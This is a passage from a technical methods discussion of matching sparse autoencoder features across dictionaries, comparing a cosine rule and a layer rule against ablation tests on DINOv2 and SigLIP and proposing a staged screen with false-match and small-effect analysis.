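Li tested two rules that predict, without running any later layers, whether a matched pair will pass his ablation test. One of them, the cosine rule, predicts a pass if the cosine is at least 0.96 for the decoder directions and at least 0.71 for the encoder vectors. He fitted these cutoffs in a separate setting.

The layer rule compares what the two features add to the activation. It applies the output error formula at the ablated layer, using these contributions in place of effects, and predicts a pass if the resulting layer error is at most 0.25. Unlike the cosine rule, it accounts for whether the features are active on the same tokens and with equal strength.

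Li added the layer rule after seeing the results, so it could have worked on the original images only because he chose a rule that happened to fit them. He therefore tested both rules on 500 new images, then on the same images with a second sample of features. In both tests he used a layer cutoff of 0.246, which he fitted in the separate setting.

| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
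|---|---|---|---|
| Original images: cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Original images: layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Fresh images: cosine rule | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Fresh images: layer rule | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| New features: cosine rule | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| New features: layer rule | 33 | 32 | 38 |

The layer rule did better every time. It also made about as few errors as we could expect, since the ablation test itself gave different results on two halves of the original images for 28 to 46 pairs.

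The total number of errors can be misleading when few pairs pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, a rule that rejected every pair would make only 304 errors. The share of passing pairs that a rule rejects and the share of accepted pairs that fail are more useful measures. In Li's counts on the fresh images, the layer rule rejected about 11% of the passing pairs at layer 6 and 1% in the other two settings. Of the pairs it accepted, between 0.6% and 2.8% failed.

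Li points out that rejecting a good pair only leaves a match unused, while accepting a bad one means relying on an ablation that has a different effect. He picked out eight pairs on which the layer rule and the ablation test had consistently disagreed, and tried them on 250 more images. Seven no longer met his strict standard for a lasting disagreement. The eighth, a bad pair from layer 11 of DINOv2, still did, with a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451.

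The second feature's contributions were 1.08 times as large as the first's, and its effects were also about 1.08 times as large. With these ratios, the output error formula gives a similarity of 0.92 at the ablated layer and 0.79 at the output. Size doesn't explain this drop, so the one remaining layer must have responded more strongly to the part in which the features differed. Normalization was not the main cause, because the output error was already 0.408 before the final normalization.

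Once the activations are available, the layer rule takes about 0.010 seconds per pair at layer 6. At that rate, 2,560 pairs take 26 seconds, compared with 46 minutes for the ablation test. Li also considered accepting the prediction when both rules agree and running the ablation test only when they disagree. This would mean testing 37 to 68 pairs per setting but would correct only 7 to 10 of the layer rule's errors. Testing every pair that the layer rule accepts would take longer but would catch all the bad matches, including the one above.

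These error rates may not carry over to language models. Many language-model SAEs have more layers after them than Li's did, so a small difference can grow more. The rule's accuracy also depends on which output is measured. When Li measured effects only on the vector that represents the whole image, the layer rule was wrong on 44 to 93 pairs instead of 27 to 42. Li found all his pairs by matching decoder directions, so the results don't show how many good matches with different directions the rule would reject.

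### A staged screen

Combining these methods gives a screen in four stages. Suppose we want to compare two dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer, using the 200 short prompts and 20 output numbers from before. We keep ten candidates per feature after the first stage, 500 pairs after the second and 300 after the third. If a typical feature is active on 16 of the prompts, the costs are:

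| Stage | Cost | Good matches it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist by activation or direction | 200 ordinary runs | Features with similar effects but different activation patterns or directions |
| Compare gradient estimates | 4,000 backward passes | Features with saturated or nearly canceling effects |
| Ablate both features in each remaining pair | 16,000 ablations | Split features, and features with backups |
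| Repeat on 200 new prompts | 9,600 ablations | Pairs close to the cutoff |

This takes about 34,000 runs if each backward pass counts as two ordinary runs. Ablating every active feature in both dictionaries could take 512,000 runs, even without the check on new prompts.

If we want features whose effects match on each input, it is safer to shortlist pairs by activation similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that activation similarity sets an upper limit on causal similarity when the later layers are linear. In that case, we could discard every pair with an activation similarity below 0.87, the minimum for passing Li's test. A cutoff nearer 0.5 would allow for nonlinear layers and keep both halves of a feature that splits evenly.

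Based on Li's data, activation similarity seems informative by itself. With a cutoff fitted in the separate setting, it gave 41, 57 and 45 wrong predictions on the fresh images, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule. The ratio of the features' strengths was nearly useless, with 328 to 1,102 wrong predictions.

If we shortlist by direction instead, we can recover some of the missed matches by comparing the gradient estimates of every pair of features. With 4,000 numbers per feature, this takes about a trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. We can then add each feature's best few matches by estimated effect to its shortlist.

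The gradient stage is the most likely to drop important features without our noticing. A feature with a large contribution but an estimated effect near zero is worth checking with integrated gradients or a real ablation. We should also ablate some of the rejected pairs. If none of 300 randomly chosen rejects turns out to match, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them do. But 1% of the roughly 163,000 pairs rejected at this stage would be more than 1,600, several times the number we kept, so it is better to sample most heavily just below the cutoff, where missed matches are most likely.

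At the ablation stage, split features and features with backups need joint ablations. The new prompts in the final stage should include different wording.

### Why do small error rates matter?

Two dictionaries of 16,384 features form 268 million pairs. If 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs passes the test by accident, searching every pair gives about 27,000 false matches, more than one for each feature in the first dictionary. If 20% of those features have a real counterpart and the search finds them all, that adds about 3,300 true matches, so only about 11% of the matches would be real.

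A shortlist leaves fewer pairs that could match by mistake. With ten candidates per feature, 164,000 pairs remain, and the same rate would give about 16 false matches. The real number would probably be higher, because the shortlist selects features that are active on the same tokens, and unrelated pairs of such features are more likely to pass.

This is why we need to measure the false-match rate under the same conditions as the search. None of Li's 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. If we treat those pairs as independent, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,500. That is low enough for his one-to-one matching, where 6,144 pairs would give at most about four false matches, but a search over 268 million pairs could still give up to about 175,000.

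The false-match rate would have to be 1 in 10 million to keep the full search to around 27 false matches. We can't check such a low rate with a few thousand ablations. Gradient estimates let us compare tens of millions of shuffled pairs, at least for setting the second-stage cutoff. For a shortlist, the shuffled partners should also have activation patterns similar to those of the real partners.

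Retesting the matches on new prompts removes nearly all of those that were due to chance. If each false match had another 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, only about 3 of the 27,000 would remain. But some false matches have a cause that recurs, such as general damage to the output. More prompts of the same kind won't remove these, so we need a wider range of prompts or more detailed output measures.

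### What if the effects are too small to compare?

Some features are rarely active on the test prompts. The unstable GPT-2 features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied were active on 0.18% of tokens, which would be about seven tokens in 200 prompts of 20 tokens each. Researchers can search a larger body of text for tokens where either feature in the pair is active and add those tokens to the test.

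Other features are active but have almost no effect. Li excludes a feature if the squared size of its effect is less than one hundred-millionth of the squared size of the output. Every feature he sampled was at least 182 times this minimum, so the rule only prevents division by a number close to zero and doesn't show that an effect is large enough to matter.

Rounding limits how small an effect researchers can measure in a language model. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a logit is 20, an effect of 0.02 will usually be rounded to zero and will occasionally appear as 0.125. Effects this small are common in early layers, so researchers should measure them in 32-bit precision.

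Estimation errors also make small effects look like mismatches. If two features have identical effects, but the estimate for each contains an independent error as large as the effect, their measured similarity will be only about 0.5. A screen should therefore have a third outcome, "too small to compare", alongside match and mismatch. We can set its cutoff by ablating a sample of features and measuring how far the estimates are from the actual effects. The share of features with this outcome should be reported with the match rate, because leaving out every weak feature could make two dictionaries seem much more alike than they are.
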